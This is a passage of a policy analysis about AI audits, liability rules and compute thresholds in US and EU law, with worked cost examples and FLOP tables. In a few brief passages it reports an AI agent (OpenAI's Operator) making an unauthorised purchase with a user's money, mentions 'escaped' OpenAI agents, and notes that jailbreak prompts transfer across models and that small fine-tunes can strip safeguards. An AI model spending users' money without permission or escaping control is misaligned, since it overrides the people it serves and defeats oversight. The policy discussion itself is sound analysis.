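In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI systems accountable, and received more than 1,400 comments. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 recommended that the government develop guidelines for auditors and that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI where needed. The second recommendation covered classes of models as well as finished systems, so it could apply to a frontier model or to a hiring tool. It was not binding and did not specify what an evaluator should test.

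The AI Now Institute had already warned against relying on audits. *Algorithmic Accountability*, also published in April 2023, argued that audits direct attention to a system's technical flaws and away from whether anyone should use it. Large technology companies can help write the standards and may sell auditing tools, so an audit regime could strengthen the firms it is supposed to restrain. Like Brian Chen's objection to the "AI safety" agenda, this is partly a worry that audits will replace firmer measures, such as limits on data collection or stronger competition law.

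Supporters of audits reply that stronger rules need evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) gives an example from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied other airlines with its booking software. An audit found that the software listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this as the whole point of building the system. Regulations to stop the practice followed. The committee had also noted in a 2025 analysis that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams.

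The airline case is good evidence against the claim that audits always displace regulation, though it is only one case. AI Now's objection is strongest when the law requires little besides the audit, as in New York City.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, although it might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

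For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the tools from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, has decided that it doesn't apply, or uses no such tool.

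Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not define the tools or auditor independence clearly enough, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why the students found so few reports.

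Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

These findings are good evidence that a mandate fails if companies decide whether it covers them and the city rarely checks, but weaker evidence against audits in general. The published ratios are also weak evidence about discrimination in the city as a whole, because employers with embarrassing results had the most reason to decide the law did not apply to them.

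### Audit clauses in SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislators tried twice to require audits of frontier developers. SB 1047 at first offered only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), amendments in June made audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a covered model, and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. A private auditor could have held up a release by refusing the certificate, although the committee said the bill did not create a state licensing regime.

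A later version dropped the certificate but brought the audits forward. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with demanding rules, which required developers to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties and to take reasonable care to prevent them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them.

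*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, argued that disclosure by developers is not enough, because developers don't fully understand the risks of their own models. Deborah Raji, who researches algorithmic auditing, helped write the report, and Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, who work on catastrophic risk, reviewed a draft. The report's case for outside evaluation therefore drew on expertise from both fields, though reviewing a draft does not imply endorsing it.

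The committee cited that case when it added annual audits to SB 53 in July 2025. These were narrower than the audits in SB 1047. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and identified any passages too vague to check. A developer could therefore have passed with a weak protocol, as long as it was clear. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models. An auditor who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000, while a developer's worst repeated violations could have cost it $10 million.

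The audit requirement would have begun only in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", starting with the removal of the audits.

Bills closer to fairness advocates' concerns had similar trouble. SB 503, on biased AI in health care, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, both lost their audit clauses, according to the committee's 2026 analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wrote in a letter that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or rules of conduct for auditors, an objection that would apply to any of these bills. It was partly fair, but it would be hard to ever satisfy, because few firms will train auditors until audits are mandatory.

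### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, which California had failed to do. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring yearly independent audits. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. It takes effect in January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the duty to publish a safety framework begins in January 2028, so auditors may have little to examine before then.

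The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. But the framework concerns catastrophic risk, so the auditor has no duty to test for racial bias. The report also does not have to include a new test of the model's abilities.

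In September, California instead began by regulating the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", while AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The state must open the registry by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not perform covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, would have required auditors to enrol from January 2027. Supporters described the framework as voluntary, and it does not by itself require developers to hire auditors.

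The definitions in these bills moved towards compliance audits. In June, SB 813's minimum standard for an AI system referred to its safety, efficacy, reliability and security. Amendments in July replaced those words with "operational effectiveness" and the design of internal controls. The final laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If state law prohibits discrimination but requires no bias test, such an audit may never produce a selection ratio.

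The July version also had an optional advanced standard for developers, under which the auditor would consider foreseeable misuse, "affected populations" and the severity of potential harms. That wording could cover both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps with cyberattacks, so the advanced standard came closest to an audit that both groups could use.

Organisations from both groups, including Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI, registered support for SB 813 in July. Encode and the Secure AI Project said they would support it if it were amended. This counts as joint endorsement, but a limited one, since the list contained only ten organisations and four academics, and no national civil rights group. The organisations were also backing a system of qualified auditors, which is easier to agree on than what the auditors should look for.

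Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the developer had followed its safety framework and, unlike the auditor in SB 53, whether the framework was adequate. In September, a coalition also demanded mandatory audits in a letter to Congress.

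### Who pays, who accredits and who sees the results

| | SB 1047, later version | SB 53, July 2025 version | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | Yearly | Twice a year |
| Main question | Did the developer meet the bill's safety duties? | Did it follow its own protocol? | Did it comply with the law? | Did it comply, and are its safeguards adequate? |
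| Control over auditors | State regulations on audits | Required expertise, but no accreditation | General auditing standards and best practices | Federal licence |
| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| What is published | Redacted report | No report that names the developer | High-level summary | Combined findings |

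Under all four texts, the developer hires the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish outside evaluators from contractors and value outsiders partly because they have no commercial ties to the developer. By that standard, the "independent third-party" auditor in SB 53 looks more like a contractor. Illinois requires conflicts of interest to be disclosed, but the developer still pays the auditor.

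In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer, and that the government fund them or arrange pooled funding. The whole industry could then pay for evaluations without any company choosing its own evaluator. Anthropic sells the models these evaluators would examine, but on this point its proposal is stricter than the Illinois law.

Accreditation requires someone to set the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 813's seven commissioners couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. TechNet, another trade association, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes and that companies would face conflicting standards. Encode worried about the governor's control over appointments. The bill's author accepted amendments that let the Assembly speaker choose a civil society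 member and a Senate committee choose a member to represent workers. Another seat would go to an academic who studies AI safety, so fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers could both help write the standards, depending on who is appointed.

The order in which a state acts also matters. Illinois requires audits now and relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", which the business groups say hardly exist for AI. Early audits there may be superficial. California will have registered auditors first, but it could wait years for a law requiring frontier developers to use them.

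Access has to match the type of audit. Documents and interviews may be enough to check a developer's procedures, but a capability evaluation requires the model, and a test of outcomes in hiring or housing requires records that the employer or landlord usually holds. Anthropic wanted evaluators to have access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports. This would have covered unreleased models like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, but it would not help an auditor checking how a customer's hiring software had treated Black applicants.

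The case for publishing audit results depends on the harm, as it does for incident reports. A law could reasonably require full publication of selection rates and allow redactions in capability reports. Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators publish their disagreements with the developer, including over whether its redactions were justified, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information.

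### Researchers without an invitation

Some of the best-known audits of AI had no official mandate. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it rated Black people as riskier than white people with similar records. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed this.

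People who test current AI models in this way may break the developer's terms of service, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. A safe harbour is a company's promise, or a legal guarantee, that research done in good faith and within agreed rules will not be punished. Some companies already offer similar protection to security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software.

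The proposal suits both groups unusually well because the same ban could stop someone who sends a chatbot thousands of fictional job applications to test for bias and someone who tests whether it will give instructions for a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that outsiders are more numerous and more varied than a company's own testers, who often differ from the people AI harms most. However, the letter is evidence that individuals agree, not that organisations jointly endorse the proposal.

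*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect those who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. These measures partly address objections a developer might raise, such as that criminals could claim to be researchers or that publishing a flaw would help attackers. The shared system matters because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others too, so if a researcher tells only one developer, the rest may remain exposed.

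Legislators have been slower to protect uninvited researchers than to regulate official auditors. Bommasani and colleagues recommended both outside assessment and a safe harbour, but the Assembly committee that added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 did not add a safe harbour. Even a good safe harbour would only let researchers test systems they can already reach, such as a public chatbot. It would not give them access to an employer's hiring records or to a model that a developer uses only internally.

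## Liability for harm

Unlike the researchers and auditors who find faults in AI systems, courts can make someone pay for the damage. Fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers both want developers to be among those who pay. The AI Now Institute's 2023 brief, which the Center for AI Safety cited with approval, objected to developers' legal disclaimers but left open which liability rule should apply.

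### The rules a court might apply

In February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the case to show how awkwardly AI agents fit into American injury law. If Fowler had sued, the result would have depended on the rule:

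- negligence: Fowler would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his loss. OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases, so it could argue that it had been careful.
- strict liability: OpenAI's care would be no defence. In a product liability case, Fowler would still have to show that Operator was defective.
- a rebuttable presumption of fault: the court would assume that OpenAI had been careless unless OpenAI proved otherwise.
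- joint and several liability: if a supermarket had built the agent on OpenAI's model and both companies were liable, Fowler could recover the whole $31.43 from either. The companies would then divide the cost between themselves.

A statutory discrimination claim works differently, because the statute defines the wrong and who may sue. A disparate impact claim, for example, can succeed against even a careful employer, but it covers only characteristics that the law protects. An applicant whom faulty software rejected at random would need another legal basis to sue.

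Haykel argues that negligence law fits AI poorly, partly because the industry has few settled standards against which a court could judge a developer's care. Several companies may also have contributed to the harm, and the user may share the blame. Fowler, for example, had logged Operator into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. In four states and Washington, D.C., a person who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. In another 33 states, the claim fails once their share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. These rules matter less to a job applicant or a bystander, who usually had no control over the system.

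Haykel suggests a presumption against the developer when an agent injures someone by departing from published reliability methods or best practice. The developer could rebut it by showing that it had followed the relevant standards or, if there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. The economic argument is that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users because they control the design and training data.

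### Two risks with the same expected harm

Liability can fail in different ways for the harms that each group fears. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 50,000 applicants who each lose $2,000 in pay, for a total harm of $100 million. Suppose also that an advanced model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its expected harm, the damage multiplied by the probability, is also $100 million. Each product comes from a company worth $50 billion.

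Few rejected applicants would sue alone, because a lawyer and a statistician would cost far more than $2,000. If 100 sued and won, the company would pay $200,000, which is 0.2% of the harm. It would have little financial reason to spend even $1 million fixing the tool. Strict liability would make each case easier to win, but many would still not be worth bringing. In a class action, one lawsuit covers everyone affected, so the applicants could share the costs and might recover the full $100 million. They would also need a right to sue, because if only a public authority can enforce the law, they depend on its budget and priorities.

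Many people would sue after a trillion-dollar disaster, but a company worth $50 billion couldn't pay them more than that. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the company's expected payment is $5 million. Eliminating the risk for $60 million would spare the public $100 million of expected harm but leave the company $55 million worse off. Under a negligence rule, a company with an even chance of persuading a court that it had been careful would expect to pay $2.5 million. Strict liability would double that to $5 million, but no standard of liability could raise it further.

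Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies' safety measures. If a company had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200 billion in harm and had to insure against the full amount, a premium that matched the risk would be $20 million.

| Rule | Company's expected cost: hiring tool | Company's expected cost: disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, individual lawsuits | $0.2 million | $5 million |
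| Strict liability, class actions | $100 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability, class actions and $200 billion of insurance | $100 million | $25 million |

Even with the insurance, victims or the state would bear three-quarters of the disaster's cost. Insurers also probably would not sell so much cover, or be able to price it without knowing how likely the disaster was. Most of the protection would have to come from rules that apply before the disaster, such as audits or licences. Fairness advocates therefore have good reason to put access to court first, whereas catastrophic-risk researchers have more to gain from strict liability, insurance and prevention.

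The contrast is weaker for mid-sized harms. If an AI system caused an accident that cost a few billion dollars, the victims would have enough at stake to sue and a large developer could afford to pay, so ordinary liability might serve both fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers well.

Liability for harm also does little after a near miss, since there may be almost no damage to compensate. In its complaint over OpenAI's escaped agents, California seeks an injunction and civil penalties, neither of which depends on thousands of injured people coming forward.

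### The Future of Life Institute's proposals

The Future of Life Institute has called for strict liability since 2022, but it has narrowed the range of systems this would cover. In its response to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, the institute wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI and for high-risk systems such as hiring tools (Future of Life Institute, 2022). It also wanted compensation for immaterial and societal harms, which could include some effects of discrimination. A year later, Fernandez (2023), writing for the institute, kept strict liability for general-purpose AI but proposed only a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk systems, so the vendor of a hiring tool could escape liability by proving that it had been careful.

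The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), written to advise the US Senate, proposed strict liability for developing general-purpose models that were trained with more than about 10^25 FLOP or are equally capable. Developers of less advanced models, down to about 10^23 FLOP, would face a rebuttable presumption of negligence. Systems built for one field, such as hiring or lending, would stay under that field's existing law.

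The institute based its case for strict liability on the American doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. An activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. An unlikely harm can still count as a highly significant risk if it would be very severe, as with a nuclear power plant. To show that the danger from AI was foreseeable, the institute cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which roughly half gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. It added that only a handful of companies could afford to train such models.

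The point about common use is persuasive, at least for training. The survey is weaker evidence because it records opinions about the future rather than accident rates, and a judge might reasonably want more. The doctrine also concerns physical harm, so it would not help a rental applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejected.

The institute's liability recommendations don't include compulsory insurance, so on their own they would leave the company in the example with an expected payment of $5 million. But the institute also wanted audits and licences before release, which would do more to prevent the disaster than the threat of a lawsuit.

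Its request for joint and several liability is more useful to fairness advocates. A rejected job applicant rarely knows whether the employer, the software vendor or the developer of the underlying model was at fault, and under this rule she could recover full damages from any of them that was liable.

### The EU AI Liability Directive

European consumer and digital rights groups have asked for something close to the institute's 2022 position. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people to get compensation for harm from AI. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Euronews (2025).

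Some of the opposition came from within the EU's institutions. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that its internal market committee considered the law premature and unnecessary, and asked the committee in charge to propose rejecting it. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that governments generally lacked interest. The EU was already revising its Product Liability Directive to cover software, and some people doubted that it needed both laws.

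An open letter of 7 April 2025 explained why the Product Liability Directive was not enough. BEUC's announcement of the letter (2025) names six signatories: BEUC (which represents European consumer groups), ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla. The letter, CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), points out that the directive does not cover discrimination or allow a claim against a bank, insurer or public body that uses another company's AI system, even though that is the organisation an affected person deals with.

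The signatories wanted any replacement to include strict liability, meaning liability without fault. They argued that someone whom an insurer's AI system had discriminated against can't realistically prove that this particular system caused the harm. This is a good argument for easing the burden of proof, but it doesn't quite justify strict liability, because a person who no longer has to prove carelessness may still have to prove that the system caused the loss. A presumption of causation or access to the company's records would help more with that.

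The Future of Life Institute did not sign the letter. Still, strict liability in Europe comes close to being a policy that fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers endorsed separately, because one directive could have covered both general-purpose models and high-risk systems and provided for compensation for discrimination. The institute's 2022 position fits this description better than its 2023 position, which no longer asked for strict liability for hiring tools.

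A European Parliament study from July 2025 also recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, Inside Privacy reported. The Commission still formally withdrew the AI Liability Directive in October.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Developers would be liable for careless design, careless instructions or warnings, and breaking an express promise about the product. They would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

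Several of the bill's provisions would help the 50,000 applicants. It counts financial injury as harm and allows class actions and the recovery of lawyers' fees. It would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would deal with the disclaimers that worried the AI Now Institute. But its definition of harm doesn't mention discrimination, so the applicants would have to present a biased tool as a badly designed product.

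They would also find it hard to sue the employer. If the developer is part of the case and can pay, the court must dismiss the deployer unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This rule is nearly the opposite of what the European letter asked for, and it suits hiring tools poorly because their fairness can depend on the employer.

When a developer and a deployer are both at fault, the bill makes each liable only for the share of the harm it caused. The Future of Life Institute's version of joint and several liability would let the victim collect the full amount from either. If the developer were insolvent, victims could pursue the deployer for everything the developer would have owed. This could produce more compensation after a large accident, though it wouldn't come close to covering $1 trillion, and it could bankrupt a small firm that had only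 used someone else's model.

The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve organisations that endorsed the AI LEAD Act. Many of them, including Fairplay for Kids and ParentsSOS, work on children's safety, and the senators had just heard from parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots. Other endorsers include the Tech Justice Law Project, the bridging organisation Encode and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, who would gain financially from a new right to sue. The Center for Humane Technology also praised the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*.

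Neither the Leadership Conference nor the Future of Life Institute appears among the twelve, so the list is weak evidence of agreement between fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers. Encode comes closest to linking the two groups. Its vice president, Adam Billen, argued that Congress was wrong to shield social media companies and should hold AI to the same product safety law as cars and toys.

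In the libertarian magazine Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law if the lawsuit was filed afterwards, and that this raised concerns about fairness. The concern is reasonable if the aim is deterrence, since the law cannot change what companies have already done, but it is less decisive if the aim is to compensate people who have already been harmed.

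### SB 813 and legal protection in exchange for certification

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the bill's March 2025 version, under which private bodies approved by the state attorney general would certify AI systems. Certification would be a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. By September 2026, the bill had changed substantially and become a law on voluntary AI audits.

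The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and deploys it anyway. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

Haykel calls this approach the "carrot" because the promise of immunity may persuade companies to accept audits. But certifiers that depend on developers for income might compete by lowering their standards, and an audit could be out of date within months. The riskiest companies could also stay out, since certification is voluntary.

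The bill's only registered supporters were its sponsor Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, and 21 individuals. Its opponents had largely different objections. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the criteria were unclear and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, TechEquity Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the legal shield.

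The last three jointly wrote that developers needed stronger incentives because of bias, discrimination and "additional catastrophic risks". They imagined an armed AI drone accidentally shooting down a passenger plane and its developer escaping liability. No organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk appears on either side of the 2025 list, but TechEquity was evidently willing to use an argument about catastrophe to defend the right to sue.

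The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the same kind of presumption in the other direction, that the developer was careless. The presumption in SB 813 was fairly weak, because admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome it. But a Senate floor analysis of January 2026 still listed the critics as opponents, and EFF had joined them.

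By July, the bill no longer included the liability protection, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection no longer listed the consumer and equity groups as opponents. This doesn't show that they had come to support the bill, but its main threat to injured people was gone. Under the enacted text, an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can tell the jury that it passed the audit, and the injured person can argue that the auditor missed the danger. The Consumer Attorneys had said in 2025 that courts could already weigh a company's compliance in this way.

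The change made the bill acceptable to more groups but removed the main reward for taking part, so a developer with a weak safety record may see no reason to do so. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### Partial shields and the opposition to immunity

Fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers seem to agree more firmly on opposing liability shields for AI companies than on which liability rule they want. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to clarify that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI companies' own systems. Public Citizen told Congress in December 2025 that it opposed broad immunity for AI developers. In a February letter, ARI (2026) urged the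 Senate not to create a new shield by broadly overriding state AI laws.

Fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers might still disagree over a partial shield from liability. Haykel discusses the RISE Act, a federal bill that would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish detailed documentation. The professional would bear the legal responsibility, which makes sense only if the documentation reveals the system's weaknesses.

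Another option is to cap damages for certified developers. With a cap of $1 billion, the hiring company in the example could still owe the full $100 million, but the other company's expected payment for the disaster would fall from $5 million to $100,000. A fairness advocate might therefore accept a cap that would remove almost all of the deterrence a catastrophic-risk researcher wanted.

A third model in Haykel's report would give developers immunity only from lawsuits by customers who have signed a contract with them. Job applicants harmed by an employer's software and bystanders harmed in a disaster have no such contract, so they could still sue. This model would therefore do the least damage to the aims of fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers.

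### Compensation without proof of fault

Haykel's "net" is a fund that pays people who are harmed without requiring proof of fault. The US vaccine injury programme, which industry finances, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A similar fund for AI would need a list of covered harms and a payment for each. It could work well for unauthorised purchases like Fowler's eggs, because a bank statement shows the loss.

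Discrimination claims would be much harder for the fund to handle. Before paying a rejected applicant, its staff would have to decide whether the software was biased or other candidates were better, which would involve much of the work of a lawsuit. The payment also wouldn't stop the employer from using the software.

Funds can weaken deterrence too. If every developer contributes the same amount, careless developers pay no more than careful ones. If membership is voluntary, the safest companies may leave rather than subsidise the others. Basing contributions on risk would help, but nobody yet has enough data on how often AI agents cause harm. Haykel suggests a federal incident reporting programme to collect it, and small trials in areas such as financial services.

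The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund avoids part of this problem. It pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for AI could pay victims quickly after a serious accident while still making a solvent developer cover the cost. After a trillion-dollar disaster, though, the fund could recover only the company's $50 billion, and taxpayers would probably have to cover most of the rest.

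## Compute thresholds

A law that requires tests before a model's release has to specify in advance which models it covers. The EU and California do this mainly with compute thresholds. These suit catastrophic-risk researchers, who worry most about the largest models. They are much less useful to fairness advocates, because the software used to screen tenants or job applicants may be far too small to reach any threshold.

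### How to estimate training computation

For most large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations in training:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training computation in FLOP, C, is about 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should include only those.

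| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training computation | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small screening model | 10^8 | 10^10 | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | No | No |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 7 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| 400-billion-parameter model | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^13 | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |

The screening model would need about 1.7 million times as much computation to reach the EU threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model is 4% short of California's threshold and would cross it with another 1.7 trillion tokens of training.

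The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for suitable models. They also let developers calculate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Either way, the Commission wants an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That is precise enough to classify most models, but not one as close to the threshold as the 400-billion-parameter model is to 10^26.

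Training computation depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters used more computation than one with 3.8 billion because it trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

### The thresholds in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the lower threshold, so its provider would normally have to document it and summarise its training data.

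A company planning the 400-billion-parameter model should estimate the training compute before the main training run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The company can argue that the model won't be among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid these duties by citing its safeguards, since the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

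The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model could exceed the compute threshold without exceeding the cost threshold. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed, one of the Commission's assumptions, would need about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, this would cost $112 million and the bill would apply. If the price fell to $1.50, the same training would cost $84 million and the model would be exempt.

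SB 53 replaced the cost condition with a revenue threshold. Any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has some duties. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
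| Financial condition | None | Computation costs more than $100 million | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Can it cover a model below the compute threshold? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| Who can change the compute threshold? | The Commission | A state agency | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The revenue condition spares small firms, but a start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold little could train a very dangerous model and face only the lighter duties. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company that built influential models. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue figure at $100 million and covered some models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes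 to both provisions among those legislators made in response to opposition.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. In the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became responsible for the resulting model. If the company used less compute, the original developer remained responsible for keeping the model safe.

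The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could do this. According to leaked figures that the committee thought were roughly right, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that amount.

Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 200,000 tokens would take about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the computation needed to train the small screening model, and about one 60-millionth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, since a model might only become more polite. But nobody had shown that fine-tuning became dangerous anywhere near the threshold, and the committee expected evidence on this to emerge later.

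The final bill added a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024). This protected small companies that adapt other people's models but did not resolve the committee's doubt.

The EU has a similar gap. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the duties for systemic risk. A criminal who removed a model's safeguards by training it on a few hundred examples would be far below the threshold.

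### Keeping the numbers up to date

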